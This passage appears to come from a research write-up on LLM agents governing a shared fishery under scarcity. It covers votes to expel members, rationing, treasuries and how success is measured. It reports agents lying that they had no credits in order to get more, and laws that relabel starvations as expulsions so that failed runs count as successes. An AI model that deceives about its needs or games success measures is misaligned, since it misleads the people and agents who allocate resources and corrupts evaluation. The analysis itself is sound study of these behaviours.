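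Telling agents about procedural rules deterred them from expelling a colleague more than telling them about the harm it would cause. Across the three lakes, models voted to expel half the time when the prompt had no note, 40 percent of the time when a note said the expelled agent would not survive, and 23 percent when a note said expulsion required a documented offence, public evidence and a prior warning. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found something similar in medicine. Models judged patients' moral responsibility much as people do, but did not use those judgments to decide who got scarce treatment. Extended reasoning strengthened this adherence to procedural fairness.

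An unavoidable shortage, though, may have no offender. A rule that permits expulsion only for misconduct protects members from abuse but gives the group no way to choose among five agents that have all behaved well. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on lifeboat dilemmas, notes that refusing to distinguish between people also leaves no way to choose, and suggests offering random selection as an explicit option.

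### What success should mean

Under Rehm's definition, a group succeeds if it expels four of its five members, but fails if one member starves and the other four are fed for the rest of the game. The definition separates decisions from accidents, which matters in a study of law-making, but few members of these groups would rank them that way.

The two best arrangements both succeeded in 27.5 percent of runs, but their surviving groups differed greatly in size. Among the groups that lasted twelve rounds, those with a treasury ended with an average of 4.3 members, and those with extended reasoning ended with 2.2. The extended-reasoning groups that counted as successes can't have averaged more than about 2.6 members, so they expelled more agents than the lake's capacity required.

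Some laws could make a failed run count as a success without saving anyone. The Mistral Small 4 group's law expels agents that can't reach 7 tonnes, which are exactly the agents about to starve. If they are expelled first, the run records an expulsion instead of a starvation. One successful Qwen 3.5 122B group passed a similar law, which made membership depend on whether an agent's catch cap and savings came to 7 tonnes. Four members were gone two rounds later.

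A fuller measure would include how many members the group still feeds at the end, how many it expelled, how it chose them and whether they agreed. It would also need a definition of expulsion, because the expelled agent finds another profession in one of Rehm's notes and does not survive in another. If expulsion means death, expelling four members only determines which members die.

### Expulsion, rationing, reserves and new supply

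Once the smallest lake settles at 56 tonnes, it yields 28 tonnes a round. Five agents need 35, so any remedy has to close a gap of 7 tonnes a round.

Expelling one agent closes the shortfall exactly if the lake is still full. If the group waits until the stock has fallen to 42 tonnes, the sustainable catch is 21 tonnes, which is enough for only three agents. The group must then expel more agents, unless those who remain have savings to live on while the lake recovers.

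Rationing can't make 28 tonnes enough for five agents. Equal shares would be 5.6 tonnes each, so all five would starve once their savings ran out. The checker doesn't allow such a law anyway, because it rejects any cap that would leave an agent with less than 7 tonnes including savings. Catch caps still made up 39 percent of proposals in this lake, and they could prevent waste and protect the early surplus.

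Redistribution has the same limit. In *Threshold Resource Redistribution in Spatially-Structured Kinship Networks* (2026), which simulates agents that follow fixed rules, transfers to those below a minimum generally raised the number of survivors, but the size of the increase depended on the average level of resources. Taking fish back from offenders also helps only if someone has taken too much. *Restitution Over Deterrence* reports that returning a sanctioned agent's catch to the pool by majority vote protected a fishery from a greedy outsider. The five agents here, however, are short even if each takes only what it needs.

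The treasury of 100 tonnes can cover a gap of 7 tonnes a round for fourteen rounds. The game lasts twelve, so every group with a treasury could have kept all five members alive, but only ten of the 40 did. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, while five of the eight models never succeeded.

The failures show how much a reserve depends on the laws for using it. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups proposed no valid laws, so their treasury stayed shut. A Mistral Small 4 group passed a law to top up poor agents' savings, but the program didn't deduct the fish from the treasury. The checker approved the law because nobody was poor at the time, but it would have cancelled each later payment because the payment created fish from nothing. Even agents with free access to a reserve may not manage it well, since the households in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study drained theirs.

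Paying agents according to need also gives them a reason to exaggerate that need. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the simulation in which Mira lived, describes five worlds of ten agents that needed credits to recharge their energy. In the world populated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived for 15 days without any theft or assault, but credit records confirmed 18 cases of deception. Nearly all involved agents begging for credits by claiming to have none. Each world was run once, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Rehm's laws avoid the problem by checking each agent's savings directly.

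Adding to the lake's supply is the only remedy that ends the shortage without losing an agent, but none of Rehm's groups could do it. An extra 7 tonnes a round would be enough, as would raising the lake's capacity from 56 to 70. Operators of real agents can sometimes buy more computing time or credits. They can also relax the lake's harsh assumption that an agent that misses one round's food is gone for good. If agents can pause and resume, five of them can share a supply of 28 by taking turns, with four working each round on 7 apiece while the fifth waits.
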